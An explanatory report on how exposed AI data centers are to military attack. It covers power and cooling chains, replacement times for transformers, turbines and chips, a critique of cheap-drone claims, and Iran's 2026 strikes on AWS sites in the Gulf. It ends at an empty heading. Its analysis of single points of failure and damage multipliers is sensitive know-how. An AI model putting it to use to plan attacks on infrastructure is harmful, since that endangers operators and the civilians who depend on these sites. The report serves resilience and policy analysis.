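# Vulnerability of data centers and power infrastructure to military attack

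## AI data centers, their power supply and why an enemy might attack them

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Banks use data centers to keep accounts, governments to keep records, and AI companies to build and run their models. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars. Data centers cannot be moved, and they are useless without electricity, cooling and network links. For most of their history, their owners planned for storms, fires and equipment faults. Since March 2026, owners have also had to consider air attack. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf that month, and by October Russia and Ukraine were striking each other's data centers.

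How much such an attack achieves depends partly on engineering and partly on what the attacker wants. The engineering is easier to pin down.

### Cloud sites and AI campuses

Servers, the computers that process data, use most of a data center's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy demand from AI* estimates that they account for around 60% of electricity use at a modern data center on average, with storage using about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient large site to over 30% at an inefficient one.

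An ordinary cloud site hosts websites, databases and company software, mostly on general-purpose processors. Training and running AI models takes compute, which is processing capacity supplied mostly by AI chips. The most common AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. They exchange data constantly, so engineers pack them close together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, uses as its standard example an Nvidia cabinet, or rack, that is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts. A rack in a non-AI data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. The gap is widening. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by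 2027.

Data center sites have grown along with their racks. A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), according to the IEA, and a large AI site can exceed 100 MW. The largest have now reached one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 MW. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Such a site is called an AI campus, meaning a group of data center buildings in one place, built mainly for AI, with its own power and cooling equipment.

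The 1,037 MW covers only the computing hardware. Epoch estimates a whole site's peak demand by multiplying its hardware figure by about 1.2 for companies like Amazon and 1.4 for most others, which would put New Carlisle near 1,240 MW. Epoch infers many of these figures from satellite photographs of cooling equipment, and it expects about one in five of all its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Less than half of the total power reaches the chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that a typical Nvidia system requires 2.44 watts at the site's connection for every watt that reaches a GPU, with the rest going to other parts of the server, the network, cooling and conversion losses.

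Power figures for AI data centers are worth checking, because it is easy to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, put a training cluster of over 100,000 GPUs at 150,000 MW, at least five times what Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the United States to need by late 2027. The right figure is about 150 MW. Epoch estimates that in September 2024 the Colossus site in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that its hardware needed 139 MW. xAI had asked the regional utility for 150 MW, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’*. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, later counted 200,000 chips and 300 MW at the same site. Both sets of figures work out to about 1.5 kilowatts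 per chip, including supporting equipment.

### Training and inference

An AI campus does two kinds of work, training and inference. To train a model, tens of thousands of chips work in sync on one job for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for its users and consists of many small, largely independent jobs.

Damage affects training and inference differently. If part of a campus fails during training, the whole job may stop. Developers save the partly trained model at intervals, so they lose only the work done since the last saved copy and the time the chips sit idle. Inference degrades more gradually, and another site can take it over if that site has spare chips. Distance adds little delay. In Epoch's example of a model in Texas and a user in New York, the signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 kilometers, while the model takes roughly 10 seconds to write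 a thousand-word answer.

A single data center campus can both train AI models and run them, for several customers at a time, and outsiders often cannot tell who is using the chips or for what. An enemy trying to stop a training run may well disrupt something else instead, such as a customer service chatbot.

### From the power plant to the chip

A power plant generates electricity at up to about 25,000 volts. A fact sheet from the American grid operator PJM describes how transformers next to the plant raise the voltage for long-distance lines. In the United States, these lines run at up to 765,000 volts, according to the University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*. Transformers also change the voltage between the grid and its users, and the largest are made to order.

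The high voltage reduces the energy lost as heat. Power is voltage times current, so at four times the voltage a line needs a quarter of the current to carry the same power. The heat loss is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to one-sixteenth. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) applies the same calculation inside the rack, where designers have moved from 12 volts to 48.

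The voltage comes down again in stages near the data center. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a generic design from Argonne National Laboratory. High-voltage power arrives at a substation, where large transformers lower it to a medium voltage to distribute it around the site. Switchgear, which works roughly like a house's fuse box, divides the power among many identical modules. Each module has a smaller transformer, a set of batteries and a standby generator, and feeds its own group of racks. In the paper's example, a site with 100 MW of computing hardware has forty modules, and a 500 MW site has two hundred. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a conventional layout in which power reaches the rack as alternating current, and the rack converts it to direct current at about 48 volts. Circuits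 beside the chip lower that to around one volt.

Some developers in the United States are building gas-fired plants at their data centers because grid connections are slow. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to supply data centers by 2030, most of it in the United States. Self-supply is expensive because, by the IEA's calculation, an on-site plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves to be reliable enough. Other companies place data centers beside the power plants that supply them, which is called co-location.

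Where a campus does use the grid, problems in either one can affect the other. According to the IEA, server load at an AI data center repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) warns that large data centers can substantially shift the grid's voltage and frequency when they disconnect during a disturbance or reconnect afterwards.

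### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Fans and air conditioning can cool a 10-kilowatt rack but not a 100-kilowatt one, so AI campuses use liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips, absorbs their heat and transfers it to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the computer rooms to a chiller. The chiller works like a very large refrigerator and moves the heat into the outside air. Some chillers blow air over coils. Others pass the heat to a second water loop that ends in a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates, so they need a steady supply of fresh water.

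The last stage has to be outdoors, and at this scale it takes up a lot of land. Epoch finds and measures AI campuses partly by looking for it in satellite images. A government with its own satellites can do at least as well, so secrecy offers a large AI campus very little protection.

### Backup, and the accidents it was meant for

If the grid supply fails, batteries immediately power the computers until the generators start. Generators usually burn diesel and can run as long as fuel deliveries continue. American air pollution rules discourage long use, though, and Epoch estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach a major permitting threshold within a few hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, likewise says its sites use batteries for certain functions and generators for the entire facility. Challa and colleagues also include a spare large transformer to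 cover the failure of one unit, which is the event engineers ordinarily plan for.

Cloud companies also protect a service by spreading it over several buildings. An availability zone is one or more data centers that a cloud company keeps separate from others in the same region, so that one failure does not spread. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, its zones have their own power and cooling and lie up to 100 kilometers apart, near enough for a customer to keep identical live copies of its data in two of them. AWS designed them so that no single power cut, water failure, loss of fiber links, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood would disable several at once, and another AWS text adds lightning to this list.

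Neither list includes war, which undermines the design's assumption that zones fail independently. If each zone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day and the failures are independent, two particular zones will fail together on one day in a million. If an enemy targets both, the second failure is about as likely as the first, and a gap of 100 kilometers gives little protection against weapons that fly many hundreds. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, recounts how Iran's strikes in March 2026 disabled two of the three zones in AWS's United Arab Emirates region at once. Customers who had spread their systems across zones, as the standard advice recommends, still had outages. A copy in another part of the world helped, but AWS leaves customers to arrange one.

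Availability zones protect AI training even less, because they only help services that a customer can afford to run in duplicate, and no company keeps a second gigawatt campus idle in case the first one fails.

### The weapons

Three classes of weapon recur in the cases. All can reach a fixed site from hundreds of kilometers away, but their prices differ enormously. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude, and every row has exceptions.

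| Weapon | Speed | Warhead | Price of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way attack drone | about 200 km/h; jet-powered types are faster | tens of kilograms | tens of thousands of dollars |
| Cruise missile | mostly 700 to 1,000 km/h | a few hundred kilograms | around a million dollars or more |
| Ballistic missile | several times the speed of sound | several hundred kilograms to a tonne | one million to well over ten million dollars |

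A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive and is destroyed when it hits its target. A cruise missile also flies like an aircraft and is powered for its whole flight. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early, climbs steeply and falls on its target at great speed. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Such drones cost several times that much, and one small warhead will not level a campus, but the drone is still far cheaper than the facility.

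### Four results

The mildest result of an attack is interruption. The machines are intact but have no power, cooling or network, and they work again once these are restored. Repairable damage is more serious because the operator has to mend or clean equipment before restarting. Fire and water can do as much of this damage as the explosion. After the March strikes, AWS reported structural damage, loss of power delivery and water damage from firefighting, in a statement that Fortune (2026) reproduced.

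If an attack destroys equipment, the operator must buy replacements. The delay varies widely by part and depends on factory production, waiting lists and which suppliers are willing to sell. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the Russian company Yandex ran its supercomputers on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

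An operator can replace destroyed hardware, but it can recover lost data only if a copy exists elsewhere. A bank that keeps a copy of its records in a second country, for example, can lose a building without losing its accounts. AWS told customers in September 2026 that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged Gulf sites. A trained AI model is also data, and it is small compared with the amount these buildings hold. An attacker who destroys a campus removes its capacity to train and run models, but the owner still has the model if it keeps a copy elsewhere.

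### Four aims

An attacker may want to hurt the economy. Vogt and Kollars stress that a strike on a data center harms both its operator and every organization that depends on it. The March strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms. A lasting interruption is enough to cause this kind of harm, though the harm shrinks as customers move their work elsewhere.

An enemy might also attack a data center to weaken the armed forces that use it. Militaries rent commercial cloud capacity, so a data center can be a dual-use site, serving both civilians and armed forces. The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction gives a definite military advantage. Whether a given data center qualifies depends on what runs there, which the attacker may not know. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other American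 security agencies have little spare capacity to replace any they lose, particularly in wartime. If so, even a short interruption at the right moment would help an enemy.

Coercion, by contrast, depends less on damage already done than on the threat of more. Heavy investment in data centers gives a government's enemies something to threaten. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was showing how many ways it had to make fighting it more damaging for its opponents. An attacker seeking to coerce a government may gain more by striking with one drone and publishing a list of further targets than by destroying a site.

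The last aim, slowing a rival's AI development, is the hardest to achieve. An interruption of a few days delays a developer by only a few days. To set a leading AI power back by a year, an attacker would have to destroy a lot of equipment, probably at several sites, and the victim would have to be unable to replace it or rent compute elsewhere. None of the 2026 strikes came close to doing this. Martin expects those on Yandex to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global race, since Russia was far behind the leaders.

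One theory nevertheless puts this aim at the center of relations between the great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major state could tolerate a rival on the verge of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival might either dominate everyone else or lose control of the AI. Each state would therefore sabotage such a project, and would hold back from the race because it expected the same from its rivals. The measures they describe escalate from espionage through covert tampering and open cyberattack to physical strikes on data centers or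 their power plants, and then to wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but the threat still matters to their argument because they believe nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the missile threat would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. MAIM would then depend on strike credibility, meaning how far a state believes a rival would carry out a threatened attack, and on whether the attack would set the victim back years or only weeks.

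## The parts of a gigawatt AI campus and how long each takes to replace

How long an attack delays an AI developer depends mostly on which equipment it damages and how quickly the owner can replace it. The campus at Abilene, Texas, is a good example because many of its figures are public. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

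### Abilene in numbers

Crusoe, which built the campus, announced eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 GW of total power capacity (Crusoe 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* attributes 824 MW of this to the computing hardware. Most of the remaining power runs the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started up around the beginning of November 2026.

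Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) interprets Crusoe's announcement as up to 50,000 GPUs per building, or 400,000 for the campus. The announcement says "NVL72s" rather than GPUs, but an NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, and 50,000 racks would draw more than 5 GW. At Epoch's count, the hardware alone uses about 2 kilowatts per GPU and the whole site uses about 3, so a gigawatt at the site's connection supports about 330,000 GPUs. Newer chips use more power each. Vera Rubin is the Nvidia generation after the one at Abilene, and the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a gigawatt supports 3,557 racks of it, or about 256,000 GPUs (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

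Epoch estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, or $78,000 per GPU including its share of the buildings, power and cooling. Foxconn estimates that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs up to $47 billion, including $32 billion for racks at $9.1 million each. The power and cooling equipment costs much less. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on research by the broker Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the total cost, transformers at 5%, battery systems at 4% and cooling at 4%.

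Carrying away 824 MW of heat takes about 20 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C. Evaporative cooling would use around 29 million liters a day, but Crusoe chose a closed loop that recirculates the same water. R&D World gives the land area as 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers), while TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gives 1,400 acres (5.7 square kilometers). On either figure, the buildings' floor space equals about a tenth of the land area or less.

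An idle campus is also expensive. Epoch AI models a typical American site with 1 GW of computing hardware and estimates that it costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Under its assumptions, electricity is only about $600 million of that. Most of the remaining costs continue whether or not the computers are working, so an outage wastes roughly $900,000 an hour, or $650 million a month.

### What an outage does to the chips

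The chips normally survive a loss of power, cooling or network links.

A chip that loses power stops calculating and loses the contents of its working memory, but it works again when the power returns. Loss of cooling is more dangerous because running chips keep making heat, and a densely packed rack warms up very fast. Processors use temperature sensors to slow down as they approach their limit and switch off if they reach it, so a cooling failure usually shuts chips down as a power failure would. A voltage surge or a coolant leak can still ruin equipment, and an operator that restarts hundreds of thousands of chips after a sudden stop should expect some to fail.

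Cooling plants consist of many similar units, and losing a few forces the operator to switch off or slow down some racks. An interrupted water supply has the same effect if the cooling is evaporative. Closed loops avoid this, but Epoch notes that they use more electricity. Replacing a lot of cooling equipment takes months even if the owner already has the units. Epoch's satellite images of one Abilene building show chillers partly installed in late September 2025 and all in place by mid-January.

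If the campus loses its outside network links, the chips keep running but users can't reach the models. Training can continue if the data is already on site. Crews can usually splice a cut land cable within hours or days, and large sites normally have more than one route. Damage to the network inside a building is worse for training, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. Crusoe designed each building as a single network of up to 50,000 GPUs, so the other buildings can keep working if one network is damaged. However, a training job that spans several buildings would stop.

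### Checkpoints

Developers can resume a stopped training run from saved copies called checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), running averages that the training method needs, and a record of how far the run has got through its data.

Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. Suppose a save takes time *s*, the developer saves at intervals of *T*, and the run fails on average once every *M*. Saving takes up a fraction *s*/*T* of the time. Each failure destroys on average half an interval of work, so repeating lost work takes up another *T*/(2*M*). The total time lost is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). If a save takes one minute and the run fails every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and a typical failure destroys about ten minutes of work. Restarting the job takes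 extra time.

Developers can reasonably assume that a training job on tens of thousands of chips will have a failure every few hours, even in peacetime. They therefore need to save checkpoints anyway, and a power cut caused by a missile erases no more training progress than one caused by a faulty switch.

Fire or an explosion could destroy a checkpoint stored only on the campus, but a developer can easily send a copy elsewhere. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can transmit that in about 20 minutes. A developer that sends out copies every few hours would lose at most a few hours of progress if the whole campus burned down. It would still need somewhere to continue the run, so the time to repair or replace equipment matters far more than the lost progress.

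### Transformers and switchgear

A site with a spare large transformer can lose one and keep computing. If it loses more transformers than it has spares, part of the site will have no power until the owner finds replacements, even though the chips there are intact.

Published waiting times range from under a year to four years, partly because they cover different equipment. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives up to 50 weeks for transformers and 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in North America. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports averages from a second-quarter 2025 survey: 128 weeks for large power transformers, 144 weeks for those that raise the voltage at power plants, and 44 weeks for switchgear. PwC consultants put the wait for the highest-capacity units at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). The most recent figure is from a Johns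 Hopkins University study, which found that typical waits had grown over four years from about six months to more than two years, according to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026). Prices for large power transformers have also risen 77% since 2019.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He said utilities wait longer because their purchasing rules keep them with familiar suppliers. Tarver has a financial interest in this claim, and the magazine found his account hard to check. Still, most of a lead time is spent waiting in a queue, and some customers can get ahead of others.

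By Bernstein's 5% estimate, all the transformers at a site like Abilene would cost about $1.6 billion. Getting a gigawatt campus running a month sooner would be worth around $650 million to its owner, so the owner could pay several times the normal price for one transformer. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium. Grid operators can also reroute power and make temporary repairs long before new equipment arrives, as Ukraine's have done since 2022.

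Money would help less if an enemy damaged many sites at once or if war cut off imports. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated that imports would supply 80% of the power transformers the United States bought in 2025. Only one American mill makes the special steel for their cores. The Johns Hopkins study projects that the country will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. If the supply of materials from unstable trading partners also falls by up to 70%, the shortage grows to about 25%.

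The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* recommends a strategic reserve of important grid components. A reserve would be easier to build if transformers were more alike, since one utility's made-to-order spare may not fit another's substation. The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest standard designs so that one transformer could replace another.

### Gas turbines and the choice between grid and on-site power

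By Epoch's count, at least three of the seven American Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection. An on-site plant also makes the campus less dependent on distant power lines and on substations that the developer does not own. But it has far fewer generators than a regional grid, where other power stations can often make up for one that fails.

It also needs a constant supply of fuel. A 1.2 GW plant that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 7 million cubic meters of gas a day. A campus is unlikely to store more than a small part of that, so the plant depends on a pipeline. A proposed campus in Utah would have its own pipeline to feed a nine-gigawatt power station, according to Vogt and Kollars's Modern War Institute article. Diesel is easier to store, which is why backup generators use it, but running a whole 1.2 GW campus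 on diesel would take about 7 million liters a day, or some 200 tanker trucks.

A gas plant has several turbines, so losing one removes only part of the supply. Owners also build in surplus capacity for maintenance and breakdowns, which would make up for some of the power lost in an attack.

Beyond that surplus, a buyer would have to wait even longer for new turbines than for transformers. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had firm orders for 53 GW of gas equipment and reservations for another 63 GW in July, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The company expected to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter, and at that rate the queue would take nearly six years to fill. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova is now scheduling deliveries for 2031. An executive at its competitor Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery times across the industry had stretched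 to five years. Here too, customers will pay extra for faster delivery, according to Siemens Energy, the third manufacturer.

The turbines are not especially expensive for an AI campus. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a forecast of $600 per kilowatt by 2027. At that price, enough turbines for 1.2 GW would cost $720 million, slightly more than the cost of leaving a gigawatt campus idle for a month.

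A campus with a gas plant still needs transformers, because the power has to change voltage on its way to the racks. E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* reports waits of 18 to 36 months for electrical equipment in general. Backup generators can also be slow to arrive. Energy supply can delay a project even in peacetime. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Oracle invoked a contract clause for events beyond a party's control because of energy delays.

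A campus with both grid power and on-site gas is more resilient than one with only either. Abilene uses both. Crusoe planned the gas turbines as backup, and the site's power plan also includes large batteries and solar panels. Few developers would pay for a full backup, though, because at this scale it amounts to a second power station. Some plan to buy power from nuclear plants, which have their own dangers in a war.

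### Replacing the chips

Chips are the only part of a campus that no operator duplicates on a large scale, because they cost too much to leave idle. If an attack destroys some of them, the rest can resume work once power, cooling and the network are back, though the campus will have less compute.

Accelerators, unlike transformers, have no standard waiting time. Making an advanced chip takes several months even when the factory has room, and the largest buyers order far ahead. Abilene's history is a better guide. Oracle began delivering racks there in June 2025. The first building, with about 50,000 GPUs, was running by late September, and the last probably started up in November 2026. Filling the campus took about 17 months, even though Oracle and OpenAI are among the biggest customers in the industry.

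Construction takes about as long. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and the whole campus took about 29. If an attack leveled the campus, its owners could perhaps rebuild it in two and a half years, provided they could get all the equipment as quickly as they did the first time. They would probably rent compute elsewhere long before then.

The world's supply of AI chips could cover the loss of one campus. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and estimates that Abilene has just over one million. The industry had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so Abilene has about 5% of that total, and production has grown since. Replacing the chips of several such campuses at once would be much harder, particularly because most AI chips are made in Taiwan. If a war stopped production there,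 an American developer could not replace its chips at any price.

Chips that survive an attack still lose value while they sit without power, because newer models outperform them. Foxconn's chairman put annual depreciation for a gigawatt campus at six times its $1.3 billion electricity bill, or $7.8 billion. At that rate, the hardware would lose almost $4 billion in value during six months without a transformer.

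### The claim that a cheap drone could disable a campus for months

An influential version of this claim comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, toured a data center in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that a strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's security lead said it would take a year, or "six months at least", to get back online. The Harrises concluded that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. The published text blacks out both the weapon and the component, so readers can only infer that the weapon is a drone.

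The price is believable, since one-way attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars. The six-month estimate is less certain. It is based on one person's off-the-cuff answer about one building, and it assumes that the weapon gets through, that the whole facility depends on the damaged component, and that the owner has no spare and waits its turn for a new one. Harris and Harris report that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and that special government authorities could considerably shorten the wait for parts.

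At Abilene's cost per megawatt, $2 billion buys a site with about 50 MW of computing hardware, or half of one Abilene building. Losing that much hardware for a full year would reduce Abilene's annual compute by about a sixteenth, as much as shutting down the whole campus for a little over three weeks. That would be expensive, but it would not stop OpenAI from training models. Some hits would have larger effects, because buildings on a campus share some equipment.

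Spares would make the biggest difference. If a spare is already connected, the outage may last hours or not happen at all. A spare in storage could take weeks to move, install and test, while a new unit might take a year or more. Buying a fifth more transformers for Abilene would cost roughly $300 million, based on Bernstein's cost breakdown. That is 1% of the price of the campus, and as much as a gigawatt campus wastes by standing idle for two weeks.

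The claim is therefore plausible for a small site with no spares, but much weaker for a gigawatt campus that has a few spares and is attacked by a single drone. Several drones at once could use up the spares, and engineers who plan for accidents rarely buy enough to cover that.

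## Iran's strikes on cloud data centers in the Gulf, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against neighboring states that host American forces, striking military bases, airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities. On March 1 it also hit data centers, which were ordinary cloud sites rather than AI campuses. According to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before.

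### The first strikes

Shahed drones, which are Iranian one-way attack drones, struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third AWS facility, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but accounts differ on whether a drone hit it. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* counts all three as hit, but also quotes Amazon as saying that drones "directly struck" only the two in the UAE and that the drone in Bahrain came down nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike. A near miss is more likely, because Amazon had little reason to play down the damage at one site while admitting direct hits on two others. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain facility.

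The date of the UAE strikes is established, but sources conflict on the hour. RUSI and Georgia Tech both put the strikes before sunrise. In its first notice, which 404 Media reproduced, AWS gave the time as 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE, and said only that "objects" had struck a data center and started a fire. According to The Stack, AWS did not say that drones were responsible until nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption. Until then, customers had to decide whether to wait or move their workloads elsewhere without official confirmation of an air attack.

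### How the damage spread

The drones left the buildings standing. The satellite imagery company SynMax (2026) compared images of one UAE site and found a clear change to the roof, but far less destruction than some early reports described. Most of the disruption came from the aftermath of the strikes.

Debris started fires. Fire departments shut off both the main power supply and the generators while they put the fires out, according to The Record. Backup power doesn't help when firefighters need to cut all electricity to a building. Water from the firefighting caused further damage. Water can reach equipment that the explosion missed, and operators have to dry, inspect and test wet servers before using them again, if they still work. A warhead of a few tens of kilograms can therefore close a very large building for much longer than it takes to repair the roof.

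In Bahrain, a near miss caused a long power cut and connection problems in one availability zone. sysdesign-wiki cites measurements by the internet company Cloudflare showing that connections to the Bahrain region failed more often than usual for several days.

### Why one working zone was not enough

The strikes badly impaired two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region. The third kept running, but some services there also had trouble because they depended on the other two, according to a copy of AWS's log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. The Record reports that about 60 AWS services failed or slowed down, including the rented servers, file storage and databases on which customers build everything else.

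The way cloud databases replicate data helps explain why a healthy zone could not keep the whole region running. Many keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only if at least two copies agree, which keeps the copies consistent when a link fails. Such a database can keep accepting changes after losing one zone, but it has to stop after losing two, even if the last copy is undamaged, because one copy is not a majority.

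Spare capacity runs out in a similar way. If each of three zones has capacity *C* and normally carries a load *L*, two zones can carry the full load when 3*L* ≤ 2*C*. The operator can therefore run every zone at up to two-thirds of capacity and still survive the loss of one. Surviving on a single zone would require 3*L* ≤ *C*, which leaves at least two-thirds of the hardware idle in normal times. Few customers would pay for that to protect against an event that had never happened before March.

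The Next Web (2026) reported that the two UAE zones were fully offline for more than 24 hours and that the failures caused outages at banks, payment processors and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank was among those affected. Services that already had a live copy in another country could switch over quickly. Others had to rebuild from backups, and AWS advised them to do so outside the Middle East.

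### A strike in Tehran and Iran's lists of targets

On March 11, a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a large state-owned bank. The Jerusalem Post described the building as the bank's data center and said the bank handles most salary payments for Iran's armed forces. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* called the building the bank's digital security center and reported that several employees died.

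It is not clear who fired the missile. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) says that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes, while NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says only that American or Israeli forces reportedly did. The missile's effect is equally unclear. Online banking was down at Bank Sepah and at another state bank, but the trouble at both had begun the day before the strike, apparently with a cyberattack. IranWire doubted that damage to one building could explain outages across a whole network.

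Within hours, Iran threatened American and Israeli-linked banks and American technology companies across the region. On the same day, the Tasnim news agency published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Tasnim has ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which carried out many of Iran's strikes. CNN reports that the list included sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. A second list, on March 31, named companies instead of sites. It included 17 companies besides Amazon, according to Inside Telecom's *Iran Targets AWS Bahrain in First Kinetic War Strike*.

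Iran carried out part of the threat the next day, April 1, when it struck a site in Bahrain. The country's interior ministry confirmed that crews had fought a fire there after the strike, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). The building belonged to Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that hosts AWS equipment. Drone activity had already disrupted AWS's Bahrain region a second time on March 23.

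The IRGC also said on April 2 that it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government called the report false the next day, according to China Daily (2026). The evidence for the strike is thin, with no fire reports or satellite images like those that support Iran's claims about Bahrain, though some later accounts treat the strike as established.

On April 30, AWS told customers that its UAE and Bahrain regions were damaged and could not support their applications. It suspended billing and expected repairs to take several months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). CNN later gave April 30 as the date of the first attack on the Bahrain site, apparently confusing the status update with a strike.

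### The July strikes on Bahrain

Iran attacked the Bahrain sites again in July. On July 18, the IRGC said it had destroyed the country's main "AI hub" with ballistic missiles and drones, according to Lenta.ru's *Иран ударил ракетами по главному ИИ-хабу США* (2026). On July 21, it announced a cruise missile attack on Amazon's central infrastructure there. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted it, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC made further claims on July 22 and 24.

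Satellite images from the European Space Agency show damage at two facilities, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq, according to ICTbusiness. The conflict monitor ACLED dates the strikes on Askar to July 18 and 21 and the one on Zallaq to July 24. Some weapons therefore got through, although the images do not show which day's attack did the damage.

CNN counted at least five data centers that Iran and the United States had attacked by early August. 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report, includes the Tehran bank among them. Two sites in the UAE, two in Bahrain and one in Tehran would make five, not counting the disputed Oracle site.

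Iran's cruise missile attacks in July caused no new outage that customers could see. The Bahrain cloud region was already out of service, and AWS's status page showed no further effects or increase in repair time, according to BTW Media. Tom's Hardware noted that Amazon had long since moved its customers elsewhere.

### What AWS could not restore

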